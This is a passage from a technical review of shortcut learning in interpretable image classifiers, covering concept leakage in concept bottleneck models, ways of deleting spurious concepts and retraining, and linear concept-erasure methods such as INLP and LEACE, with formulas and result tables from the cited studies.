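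Raman and colleagues measured how much a concept's score could differ between images with the same true value for that concept. The difference shrank as they added more combinations of concepts to the training set. Waterbirds, however, has few examples of the combinations that matter most for its shortcut.

### Hard concepts and the information-bottleneck term

The simplest fix is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the label head. In the example above, 0.97 and 0.83 both become 1, so the head can no longer use the difference to distinguish water from land. Parisini and colleagues found leakage close to zero in these *hard* CBMs when they trained the encoder and label head independently. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard concepts still leaked, though less than graded ones. Training may explain part of the difference, since an encoder that is also trained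 on the label could learn to pass label information through concept errors.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep graded scores but penalise any variation that the true concept does not explain. A standard CBM requires each score to contain its concept, they argue, but never requires it to contain nothing else. Their model, the *minimal CBM*, adds a third term to the training objective. For yes-or-no concepts, and leaving out constant factors, the objective becomes:

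L_Y + β Σⱼ L_C,ⱼ + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

Here zⱼ is the internal score for concept j, and the target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Two grey-winged birds have the same target whatever their background, so any difference between their scores adds to the error. The model also adds random noise to each score, which obscures any small differences that remain. A larger γ makes the bottleneck stricter.

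To test this, Almudévar and colleagues left some attributes off the concept list and measured how much information about them the scores still contained. The leakage columns below give the share of uncertainty about those attributes that the scores remove, beyond what the listed concepts already explain.

| Dataset | Leakage, standard CBM | Leakage, strictest minimal CBM | Label accuracy, standard CBM | Label accuracy, strictest minimal CBM |
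|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday images) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The term removed all the leakage on the simple objects, but it also removed most of the accuracy, because the listed concepts contain little information about the label. On CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any leakage. Hard concepts reduce accuracy in a similar way. Autoregressive CBMs, which pass on hard values and let one concept's prediction depend on others, scored 24.2% on MPI3D and 68.9% on CIFAR-10.

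Information irrelevant to the label was easier to remove. On Shapes3D, a standard CBM reduced uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, by 20.6%. Even a small γ brought this reduction to zero.

Neither rounding nor the penalty helps if the encoder uses the background to decide whether the wings are grey. Rounding turns that decision into a 0 or 1, and the penalty pulls it towards 3 or −3. Even the independent CBM, whose encoder was not trained on species labels, did poorly on TravelingBirds.

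### Incomplete concept lists and side channels

A concept list is *complete* if, once the concepts are known, the image gives no further information about the label. Few real lists are complete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model can learn to encode information about spread in the score for tumour grade, so a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that information.

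When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they compared. Putting more weight on concept errors generally reduced leakage, but it could not make up for the missing concepts. Using a label head too simple for the task also raised leakage in seven of nine cases.

A *side channel* openly supplies the missing information by giving the label head some features that have no assigned concept. The second predictor in Yuksekgonul's post-hoc CBM is one example. A *hybrid CBM* adds a block of free units beside the concept scores, and a *concept embedding model* replaces each score with a vector. These designs recover accuracy, but like Yuksekgonul's predictor they can also pass background information to the label head, and they may make the named concepts unimportant to the prediction. Parisini and colleagues cite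 an experiment on CUB in which concept embedding models kept essentially the same accuracy after losing up to 90% of their concepts.

### Concept credible models

In 2022, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, tried to let useful unknown features through a side channel while keeping shortcuts out. They explain the difficulty with a small linear problem. Let C be a known concept, U a useful feature that nobody has named, and S a shortcut that equals C throughout training. The correct rule is Y = C + U, but every rule of the form

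Ŷ = (1 − t)C + U + tS

fits the training data equally well. A common way to choose among them is to take the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives t = 0.5 and puts half of C's weight on the shortcut.

The first method, *CCM RES*, trains a CBM on the known concepts, then trains a second model to predict the CBM's errors. In the linear problem, C explains everything S could explain, so S does not help the second model. This fails if S and U are correlated, because S can then help predict the part that U should explain.

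*CCM EYE* trains both parts of the label head together and charges more for weights on unnamed features. If θ_c is the set of weights on known concepts and θ_x the set on everything else, the penalty is

J = ‖θ_x‖₁ + √(‖θ_x‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²)

where ‖θ_x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖θ_c‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. In the linear problem, the correct rule has a penalty of 1 + √2, or about 2.4. Splitting C's weight equally with S raises it to 3.1, and moving all of it to S raises it to 4. Wang and colleagues choose the strongest penalty that does not significantly reduce validation accuracy, so the model can still use U where it needs to.

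Both methods were tested on CUB with image noise as the shortcut. In the biased data, the noise level correlated with the species through the bird's concepts. The clean test images had no added noise.

| Model | Accuracy, biased test images | Accuracy, clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and side channel, no EYE penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
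| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

The concept bottleneck model (CBM) resisted the shortcut but lost about four points of accuracy on the biased images. Adding an ordinary side channel recovered those points but made the model partly reliant on the shortcut again. Both credible models kept that accuracy and lost almost none on clean images.

The result assumes that the concept scores do not respond to the shortcut, and that the shortcut adds no information about the label once the concepts are known. Wang and colleagues ensured the first by training the concept encoder on images with noise unrelated to species. The grey-wing example violates the second, because the background still adds 0.49 bits. In such a case, the EYE penalty cannot reliably distinguish the background from a useful unnamed feature. Checking either assumption requires knowing what the shortcut is.

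Wang and colleagues also tested a case that violates the second assumption. They trained models to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, using data that linked the condition with male patients. The concepts came from a network trained to recognise an enlarged heart. CCM EYE did consistently better than the other models, but every method did much worse when the link between sex and diagnosis was reversed.

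### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because a model with an incomplete concept list cannot be accurate without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the leftover part of the representation to hold all the information about the label that the concepts lack. *Localisation* requires the information about each concept to be in the part of the representation that a person changes when correcting that concept.

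To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss called L_int, which is the label error when every predicted concept is replaced with its true value. The label head must then learn to combine correct concepts with leaked information. He tested this on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, using a hybrid CBM with 500 free units. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM, and predicted the concepts about as well as the independent CBM did. Correcting concepts also improved its predictions.

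The hybrid model appeared to use the concepts much as the independent CBM did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the two models, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM. This is good evidence that a model with a large side channel can still rely on the named concepts.

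The tests used data in which the correlations stayed the same, so their results are not evidence about shortcuts. Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcut learning aside as a legitimate concern that affects neural networks in general. His sufficiency condition may work against robustness, because it requires the model to keep everything in the image that helps predict the label in the training data. In the grey-wing example, the only such information is the background.

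Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that correcting a concept can make predictions arbitrarily worse, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This can happen when the label head has learned to use the side channel to compensate for an error in that concept. Correcting the concept leaves the side channel unchanged, so the label head still compensates for an error that is no longer there.

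L_int covers only the case where someone corrects every concept, but a busy user will probably correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With L_int alone, the average error rose above its uncorrected level at some point in 91.2% of those sequences. Adding L_mono, a penalty for corrections that increase the error, reduced this to 51.4%. The harm was usually small. The largest increase in error along a sequence averaged 0.0054 with L_int alone and 0.0004 with both terms, and label accuracy stayed at about 78%.

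Verghese and colleagues suggest that these failures resemble shortcut learning, because the label head relies on combinations of concept scores and side-channel features, and correcting a concept score breaks up these combinations. They think L_mono may reduce that dependence by exposing the head to many mixtures of correct and incorrect concepts. They tested the idea only by changing concept scores, not the images, so a side channel that carries the background would have passed the same information throughout.

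## Deleting spurious concepts and retraining the model

The simplest way to act on a spurious concept that a bottleneck has made visible is to set the label head's weight on it to zero. This changes every prediction, so a radiologist has to judge the concept only once instead of overwriting its score for each prediction. The results have ranged from a useful gain to the complete loss of a class.

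### Setting a weight to zero

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested two kinds of deletion on post-hoc CBMs. *Pruning* sets a class's weight on a concept to zero. *Pruning with normalisation* also enlarges the positive weights that remain for that class until they add up to the old total. If P is the set of pruned weights and R the set of remaining ones, each remaining weight w becomes

w × (1 + ‖w_P‖₁ / ‖w_R‖₁)

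where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the class "table" has a weight of 3 on "dog", 2 on "wood" and 1 on "flat top". Pruning "dog" leaves a total of 3, so the factor is 1 + 3/3 = 2 and the other two weights become 4 and 2. Without this step, the table class would tend to score lower than before and lose more images to the other classes.

The test images came from MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs sorted by what else appears in them. Each of ten tasks had five classes, and what appeared alongside one of them changed between training and testing. In one task, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, and the test pictures contained a cat instead.

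| Model | Before editing | Pruned | Pruned and normalised | Fine-tuned on images like the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | 65.6% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 85.9% |
| Hybrid with a second predictor | 65.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

Pruning with normalisation achieved nearly half the gain of fine-tuning without using any new images. The hybrid gained less, probably because its second predictor still carried information about the companion. Results also varied between tasks. In the task where cars moved from cats to dogs, accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, matching fine-tuning, but in the task where beds moved from dogs to cats, it stayed at 76%. Each class had only about 50 test images, so a change of a few points in a single task means little.

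In those tests the researchers knew which concept to delete. They also asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to edit models for nine tasks without telling them the shortcut. The volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune. They took 34 seconds per task on average, pruned three or four concepts, and raised accuracy on that class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Pruning the same number at random lowered it to 60.4%. In this study the hybrid gained almost as much as the plain model, rising from 64.2% to 73.6%.

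In 2026, Bénard and colleagues repeated six of the MetaShift shifts with a linear CBM limited to about ten concepts per class and got a very different result. Deleting the spurious concepts lowered average accuracy over all five classes from 85.0% to 78.1%. In the task where beds appeared with cats in training and with dogs in testing, accuracy on beds fell from 78% to zero.

They conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the shortcut. But the test beds appeared with dogs, and the model had recognised 78% of them before the deletion, so it can't have needed a cat. Its "cat" score may have responded to dogs as well. The deletion may also have lowered the bed score for pictures in general. CLIP gives almost any picture some similarity to the word "cat", so a large weight on "cat" raises the bed score even when no cat is present. Bénard and colleagues describe no rescaling after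 the deletion, and rescaling accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in the 2022 tests.

The paper's own model, the Hoeffding CBM, lost much less accuracy, falling from 84.8% to 83.1% on average and from 87% to 82% on beds. It learns a curve that turns each concept score into a contribution to the class, rather than multiplying the score by a weight. These curves start at zero and are usually almost flat until the concept is clearly present. Deleting "cat" should therefore have little effect on pictures without cats, which fits the second explanation.

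The balance between classes mattered on Waterbirds too. The Hoeffding CBM used background concepts such as "harbor", "lake", "sea" and "tree". Deleting them raised accuracy on landbirds on water from 58.0% to 97.7%, but cut accuracy on waterbirds on land from 34.9% to 11.7% and on waterbirds on water from 89.3% to 36.1%, because the edited model classified most birds as landbirds. After Bénard and colleagues retrained it on the bird concepts it had been using, it scored 68.1% on landbirds on water and 41.3% on waterbirds on land. The same deletion and retraining raised a linear CBM's worst-group accuracy from 22.1% to 35.2%. Both retrained models still misclassified more than half of the waterbirds on land.

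Concepts that look irrelevant can also add a lot to accuracy. On the everyday images of CIFAR-10, Bénard and colleagues deleted 13 concepts that made no sense for their class, such as "gymnastic apparatus" for trucks. The linear model's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.1%, so the deleted concepts' scores must have carried useful information that the concepts' names did not suggest.

Deletion without retraining can also work on ordinary classifiers. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that splits a frozen network's activations into additive parts, ranks the parts using the network's gradients, and suppresses the top-ranked ones at test time. The method raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. According to the paper, information about a shortcut may be spread over several parts, in which case suppressing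 them also removes useful features.

### Repeated correction with ProtoPDebug

A model that loses one shortcut may pick up another, so *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) repeats the deletion in rounds. Its tool, ProtoPDebug, works on networks that, like PIP-Net, compare parts of an image with learned prototypes. Each round has three steps.

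1. For each prototype, the tool shows a person the training images that match it best.
2. If the prototype matches something irrelevant, such as sky, the tool cuts out the matching area and adds it to a list of forbidden patches. The person can also pick out good patches for the network to keep.
3. The tool retrains the network with two extra terms in its training objective:

λ_f · mean_y [max act(p, f)] − λ_r · mean_y [min act(p, v)]

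Here act measures how strongly a prototype p matches a patch, f is a forbidden patch, v is a patch to keep, and the means run over the classes y. The first term penalises each class's strongest match with a forbidden patch, and the second rewards increases in its weakest match with a patch to keep. The rounds continue until the person finds nothing more to forbid.

Bontempelli and colleagues tried this on five bird species that are easily confused when their backgrounds change. The first prototypes matched branches and sky. After a person forbade the branches for one species, the network learned a prototype for a chain that also appeared in its pictures. After two rounds of correction, the person accepted every prototype, and the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, had risen from 0.56 to 0.62.

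Another test used an artificial shortcut, with coloured squares marking three of the five species in the training images. Once the network was forbidden to use the three squares, it performed as well as one trained without them, although it occasionally used water as a new shortcut. The largest gain was in recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The network was trained on images from two collections, and its F1 score on images from two others rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over several rounds.

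### How CBDebug reweights and alters the images

Each time ProtoPDebug retrains a network, the training images still contain the same correlations. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) introduces CBDebug, a five-step method that also weakens those correlations.

1. **Mark.** A person or a language model looks through the concepts the model uses and marks the spurious ones, which CBDebug deletes.
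2. **Label.** The original concept encoder scores every training image on the marked concepts. These scores stand in for the group labels that GroupDRO needs.
3. **Reweight.** CBDebug gives each image a weight that makes the marked concepts less predictive of the class.
4. **Alter.** It adds marked concepts to some of the images, leaving their class labels unchanged.
5. **Retrain.** The model trains again on the altered, weighted images.

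The third step uses *permutation weighting*. CBDebug pairs each image's concept scores with its class label, then makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the labels among the images. Shuffling breaks any link between concepts and classes. A small classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart. If η is its estimated probability that a pair came from the shuffled set, the image's weight is

u = η / (1 − η)

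Pairs that are rare in the real data but would be common without the correlation get large weights. If the concept scores identified the background perfectly, we could calculate the weights for the Waterbirds dataset from its group sizes. Waterbirds on water make up 22.04% of the training set. Waterbirds are 23.2% of the birds and water scenes are 25.9% of the backgrounds, so after shuffling, 6.01% of pairs would be waterbirds on water. A perfect classifier would give these pairs η = 6.01 / (6.01 + 22.04) = 0.214, and therefore u = 0.27. Waterbirds on land are 1.17% of the real pairs and 17.20% of the shuffled ones, so they would get η = 0.936 and u = 14.7, about 54 times the weight of waterbirds on water.

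The last column gives the average weights Enouen and Galhotra obtained from one person's choices.

| Group | Share of real pairs | Share of shuffled pairs | Weight with perfect background labels | Average weight in CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73.0% | 56.9% | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 19.9% | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 17.2% | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 22.0% | 6.0% | 0.27 | 0.6 |

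The measured weights reduce the correlation between bird and background, but they are less extreme than the ideal ones. The ideal weights would reduce the correlation from 0.87 to zero, while the measured weights reduce it to about 0.47, so the background is still a useful cue after reweighting.

The fourth step concentrates on images with low weights, which usually follow the shortcut. The probability of altering an image is

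p = [(u_max − u) / (u_max − u_min)]^γ

where u_max and u_min are the largest and smallest weights and γ is usually 2. With the ideal weights, CBDebug would alter every waterbird on water and leave every waterbird on land alone. For PIP-Net it pastes in patches that match the marked prototypes. For a post-hoc CBM it blends the photograph with a picture of one marked concept, such as bamboo, in a ratio of three to one.

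The last step retrains all of PIP-Net, but for the post-hoc CBM it trains only a new label head. The CBM's concept scores still come from the same CLIP network, so any background information in the score for "hooked beak" remains.

### Results with human and language-model feedback

Six computer science students marked concepts for both kinds of model on Waterbirds and on a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious cue is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with standard deviations over three training runs for the original models and six student sessions for the rest.

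| Method | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 ± 3.0% | 84.5 ± 2.2% | 71.9 ± 2.7% | 52.4 ± 2.0% |
| Deletion alone | 13.9 ± 15.8% | 73.9 ± 15.0% | 74.4 ± 2.2% | 55.0 ± 2.6% |
| Deletion, then plain retraining | 33.2 ± 6.4% | 84.4 ± 2.7% | 72.5 ± 1.0% | 53.3 ± 2.1% |
| ProtoPDebug | – | – | 71.6 ± 1.9% | 52.4 ± 1.4% |
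| Reweighting alone | 55.6 ± 15.2% | 87.3 ± 1.8% | 74.2 ± 4.8% | 56.1 ± 1.3% |
| Altered images alone | 25.9 ± 11.4% | 86.3 ± 4.5% | 75.5 ± 2.9% | 55.6 ± 3.3% |
| CBDebug | 51.9 ± 16.2% | 89.3 ± 1.3% | 79.4 ± 4.3% | 57.3 ± 3.1% |

Deletion alone hurt the post-hoc CBM and slightly helped PIP-Net. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that this is because the post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net used 100 to 200 and so had more left after deletion. Plain retraining recovered most of the lost performance but improved little on the original models, except for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds.

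CBDebug doubled worst-group accuracy in that case, but the standard deviation was 16 points, so the outcome of any one session was hard to predict. The students' choices may partly explain the variation. Pairs of students who edited the same post-hoc CBM agreed on only 51.4% of the Waterbirds concepts, compared with 97.9% for PIP-Net, whose concepts they judged from pictures. PIP-Net gained 7.5 points on Waterbirds, with much less variation. ProtoPDebug did not improve PIP-Net on either dataset, although it had worked on the small bird dataset its designers chose.

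Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They told it to mark a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might be linked to the label only through bias in the data. This made it practical to extend the post-hoc CBM tests to CelebA, where the task is to tell blonde from dark hair and gender is the spurious cue, and to ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs.

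The ISIC images contain seven spurious cues, including rulers, ink marks, hair and gel bubbles. The ISIC column shows AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, which is 50% for guessing. The other columns show worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8 ± 3.0% | 84.5 ± 2.2% | 8.7 ± 0.9% | 39.3 ± 3.7% |
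| Deletion alone | 2.5 ± 1.1% | 79.6 ± 12.7% | 6.5 ± 9.1% | 41.7 ± 16.9% |
| Deletion, then plain retraining | 38.0 ± 5.5% | 83.0 ± 2.2% | 22.2 ± 5.9% | 37.7 ± 5.9% |
| Reweighting alone | 61.9 ± 15.8% | 84.1 ± 5.2% | 53.3 ± 5.3% | 52.6 ± 5.2% |
| CBDebug | 58.3 ± 6.0% | 87.5 ± 2.8% | 51.3 ± 3.9% | 58.0 ± 11.6% |

GPT-3.5 marked more concepts than the students did. With its feedback instead of theirs, CBDebug did six points better on Waterbirds and two points worse on MetaShift, but these differences are too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Deletion alone did worse on Waterbirds with GPT-3.5's feedback, perhaps because it left the label head with fewer concepts.

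On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 42.6 points while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The 19-point gain on ISIC is much weaker than it looks, because the original model ranked lesions worse than chance on test sets that changed the cues it relied on. CBDebug raised the score to 58.0%, less than one standard deviation above chance. Altering the images without reweighting them lowered the score to 18.6%. Enouen and Galhotra mention the risk of blending generated concept pictures into medical images.

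### New backgrounds replace the deleted ones

The post-hoc CBM's top concepts on Waterbirds show why plain retraining helped so little. Each cell lists three of the class's top five concepts.

| Class | Original model | Deletion, then plain retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | harbor, lake, gull-like body | water, hooked seabird beak, duck-like body | duck-like body, hooked seabird beak, orange wings |
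| Landbird | forest, tree, olive crown | bamboo, olive upper tail, olive breast | olive upper tail, olive crown, hawk-like body |

After people deleted "harbor" and "lake", the retrained model used "water", and after they deleted "forest" and "tree", it used "bamboo". The concept list had hundreds of entries, including many kinds of scenery, but the label head gave most of them no weight. "Water" adds little when a model already has "harbor" and "lake", so it may have had no weight before the deletion. If so, a person who reviewed only the concepts in use would not have seen it. After the deletion, "water" is the best remaining indicator of the background, which still predicts the label in 95% of the training images.

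Similar replacements occurred on MetaShift, where "bookcase" was one of the top concepts for cats. Plain retraining added "bedroom", another sign of an indoor scene. On CelebA, both plain retraining and CBDebug removed "male face" and "female face" from the top concepts, but some of the replacements did not make sense. CBDebug's top concepts for dark hair included "dark color", which fits the task, but also "granite", "mirror" and "house".

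Reviewing the full concept list would stop "water" from coming back under its own name. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to delete concepts repeatedly while avoiding most of the computation of retraining. It uses *influence functions*, which approximate the effect of a small change in the training objective, to estimate how a model's parameters would change if it were retrained without a concept. But the method approximates plain retraining, so if plain retraining would bring in "water", a good approximation should too.

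None of the top ten concepts after CBDebug describes a background. This is encouraging, but concept names are weak evidence about a model built on CLIP, because scores for bird concepts can still carry information about the scene, as Kim's post-hoc CBM showed. CBDebug's 51.9% suggests that much of the shortcut remained in this model too.

### How much of the gain comes from reweighting

For the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, reweighting seems to account for the whole gain. Reweighting alone reached 55.6%, compared with 51.9% for the full method, and altering the images without reweighting had no effect. Enouen and Galhotra also varied γ, using GPT-3.5's feedback. Larger values leave more images unaltered, so the method approaches pure reweighting. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2%, 58.3%, 58.9% and 62.5% for γ of 1, 2, 5 and 10, with no clear trend given standard deviations of 6 to 13 points. PIP-Net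 benefited from the combination, reaching 79.4%, compared with 74.2% and 75.5% for the two parts separately.

Reweighting still depends on the concepts, because the weights come from the concept scores and a person's decision about which concepts to mark as spurious. In this method, interpretability is mainly a way to get approximate group labels with little effort. It also lets the person keep a concept that correlates with the label for good reason, or one that will still be useful where the model will be deployed. However, CBDebug applies each decision to the whole task, whereas ProtoPDebug lets an expert keep "snow" for one class and forbid it for another.

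Comparing CBDebug with methods that use no human feedback gives some idea of how much the feedback helps. Enouen and Galhotra trained PIP-Net with JTT and with *Learning from Failure*, which trains one network to exaggerate the shortcut and gives more weight to the images that network finds hard. On Waterbirds, JTT scored 71.7%, about the same as the original model, Learning from Failure scored 75.4%, and CBDebug scored 79.4%. On MetaShift, Learning from Failure was only 1.3 points behind CBDebug. Human feedback therefore added about four points on Waterbirds and close to nothing on MetaShift, though the settings for JTT and Learning from Failure had to be chosen by average accuracy, which Liu and colleagues had found to be a serious handicap for JTT.

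*Mind the Tail* (2026), which uses concepts to select a smaller training set, separates the effect of concepts from that of group balance more directly. On Waterbirds, 18.8% of the images its method selected went against the usual pairing of bird and background, compared with less than 10% for the other methods tested. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%. Random selection with the same group balance as the concept-based set gave 63.7%, still below the concept-based method. Choosing difficult images with that same balance gave only 52.2%. Balance therefore explains a large part of the advantage, but which images represent each group also matters.

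Methods that use true group labels still score higher. PIP-Net reaches 79.4% after CBDebug, compared with 86.3% for GroupDRO and 92.2% for DFR in Alavi's comparison, although Alavi used a different pretrained network. Part of the gap could come from the network and part from errors in the concept scores. Running permutation weighting with the true background labels would separate the two, because only the labels would change.

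The choice of network and concept list can matter as much as the editing method. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) measured a worst-group accuracy of 57.9% for an unedited post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. That is 32 points higher than Enouen and Galhotra's original model and about equal to the 58.3% that CBDebug reached with GPT-3.5's feedback. With the students' feedback, CBDebug reached 51.9%.

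Eisenberg and colleagues' own model reached 72.0% without group labels in its training objective. It divides each image into regions, scores the concepts in each region separately, and learns how much weight to give each region. Because bird and background usually fall in different regions, a person can delete the background itself instead of a list of words for it. In a test on 1,000 images, keeping only the foreground regions barely changed average accuracy but raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1%. Keeping only the background regions lowered it to 30.3%. This kind of deletion works only if the shortcut occupies its own part of the image, and it fails if the segmentation software misses the bird or merges it with the background.

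## Erasing a concept direction from a hidden layer

Most image classifiers have no bottleneck, so they have no named scores to delete. Their hidden layers can still encode a concept such as "water background", and a person can remove it by editing the activations, usually in the last hidden layer.

The edit starts from a concept direction. As in post-hoc CBMs, this can be the weights of a *probe*, a linear classifier trained to predict land or water from the activations. Another option is to subtract the average activations of the land images from those of the water images. After scaling this direction to a vector v of length 1, we replace each image's activations h with Ph, where

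P = I − vvᵀ

The identity matrix I leaves h unchanged, and vvᵀh is the part of h that lies along v. If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), that part is 2v, or (1.2, 1.6), so the projection (I − vvᵀ)h is (0.8, −0.6). After the projection, every image's activation has a component of zero along v. The researcher can keep the final layer frozen or retrain it on the projected activations.

### INLP and LEACE

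Projecting out one direction often leaves the concept readable. *Null It Out* (2020) explains that several directions may each capture part of the concept, so a new probe can still predict it better than chance. The paper's method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), trains a probe, projects out its weights, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats, removing one more dimension each round.

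*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared INLP with a single projection along the difference of means. In tests on gender in word representations, one projection blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between randomly chosen words less. The difference of means is a good choice because a linear probe can reduce its expected loss only if the two groups' average activations differ, and removing that direction makes the averages equal.

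*Least-squares concept erasure*, introduced in *LEACE* (2023), also closes the gap, but with the smallest possible average change to the activations. Let δ be the difference of means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. For a yes-or-no concept, the edit is

r(h) = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction is a single number that estimates how far the image lies towards "water", and LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ. LEACE needs concept labels only to fit the formula, so it can be applied to new images without them.

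After this edit, no linear probe has a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The guarantee holds for the data distribution used to fit the eraser and for every convex loss, including the logistic loss that many probes minimise.

LEACE's guarantee does not extend to accuracy or ranking. Suppose a weighted sum of the activations after erasure is 1 for 90% of water images, −9 for the other 10%, and 0 for every land image. Both groups average zero, as LEACE requires, yet a cut-off at 0.5 would classify 95% of a balanced set correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which measures ranking.

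The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear probes. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) note in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that such probes can still recover a concept after linear erasure. This matters less just before a linear final layer than at earlier layers, where the layers that follow can act as nonlinear probes. Their method uses a projection intended to make the distribution of activations, not only the average, the same for each value of the concept. Removing more dimensions erases more of the concept but also more of the other information in the activations.

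### When core and shortcut directions overlap

LEACE's guarantee also doesn't cover the core feature. Suppose a network represents "water" along v and "webbed feet" along u, two unit vectors with cosine similarity 0.8. In suitable coordinates, v = (1, 0) and u = (0.8, 0.6). Projecting out v turns u into (0, 0.6), so the signal for webbed feet falls to 60% of its strength, while noise at right angles to v stays the same.

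A different linear map can delete v and keep u intact. It divides the second coordinate by 0.6 and multiplies u by the result. But it turns the input (0, 1) into (1.33, 1), which is 1.67 times as long, so it amplifies any noise in the second coordinate.

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) proves that any linear map that deletes a direction v and preserves a direction u must lengthen some input by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between u and v.

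| Cosine between core and shortcut | Squared length of core feature kept by projection | Minimum amplification for exact separation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 3.20 |
| 1 or −1 | 0% | Impossible |

They measured the damage only in the last case. Their model is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It compresses 16 features into four hidden dimensions, and they placed two features, A and B, in exactly opposite directions. The table shows what happened to A when they tried to remove B, averaged over 30 models. An AUROC of 0.5 means the model's output for B no longer detects B.

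| Edit | AUROC for B | Squared error on A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Retrain the outputs to suppress B | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Both erasers removed B but more than doubled the error on A. Given how often A appears and how large it is, a model that always output zero for A would have an error of about 0.041, so the edits left nothing useful of A.

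Suppressing B at the output left A intact, but B remained in the hidden layer. In a larger set of 100 such models, restoring only the bias of B's output raised the AUROC for B from 0.505 to 0.815. When Samanta and colleagues let the hidden layer change during suppression, a linear probe for B scored 0.511, almost chance, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.722. Adding a little noise to the activations reduced that to 0.502, so the remaining trace was faint. A linear probe's failure to detect a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost it.

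In networks that learned their own directions, the directions for features A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs. This rose to 116 of 240 when the researchers made the two features appear together least often, although that change also altered how common each feature was. Nobody has shown that the same happens to the directions for birds and backgrounds in an image network.

### Why a probe for the shortcut picks up the core feature

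Erasure can damage the core feature even when the network represents it in a direction orthogonal to the shortcut. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace the problem to the probe. If birds and backgrounds are correlated in the data, a probe for the background can do better by also using bird features. They prove that this can happen even when the background features alone would give the probe 100% accuracy.

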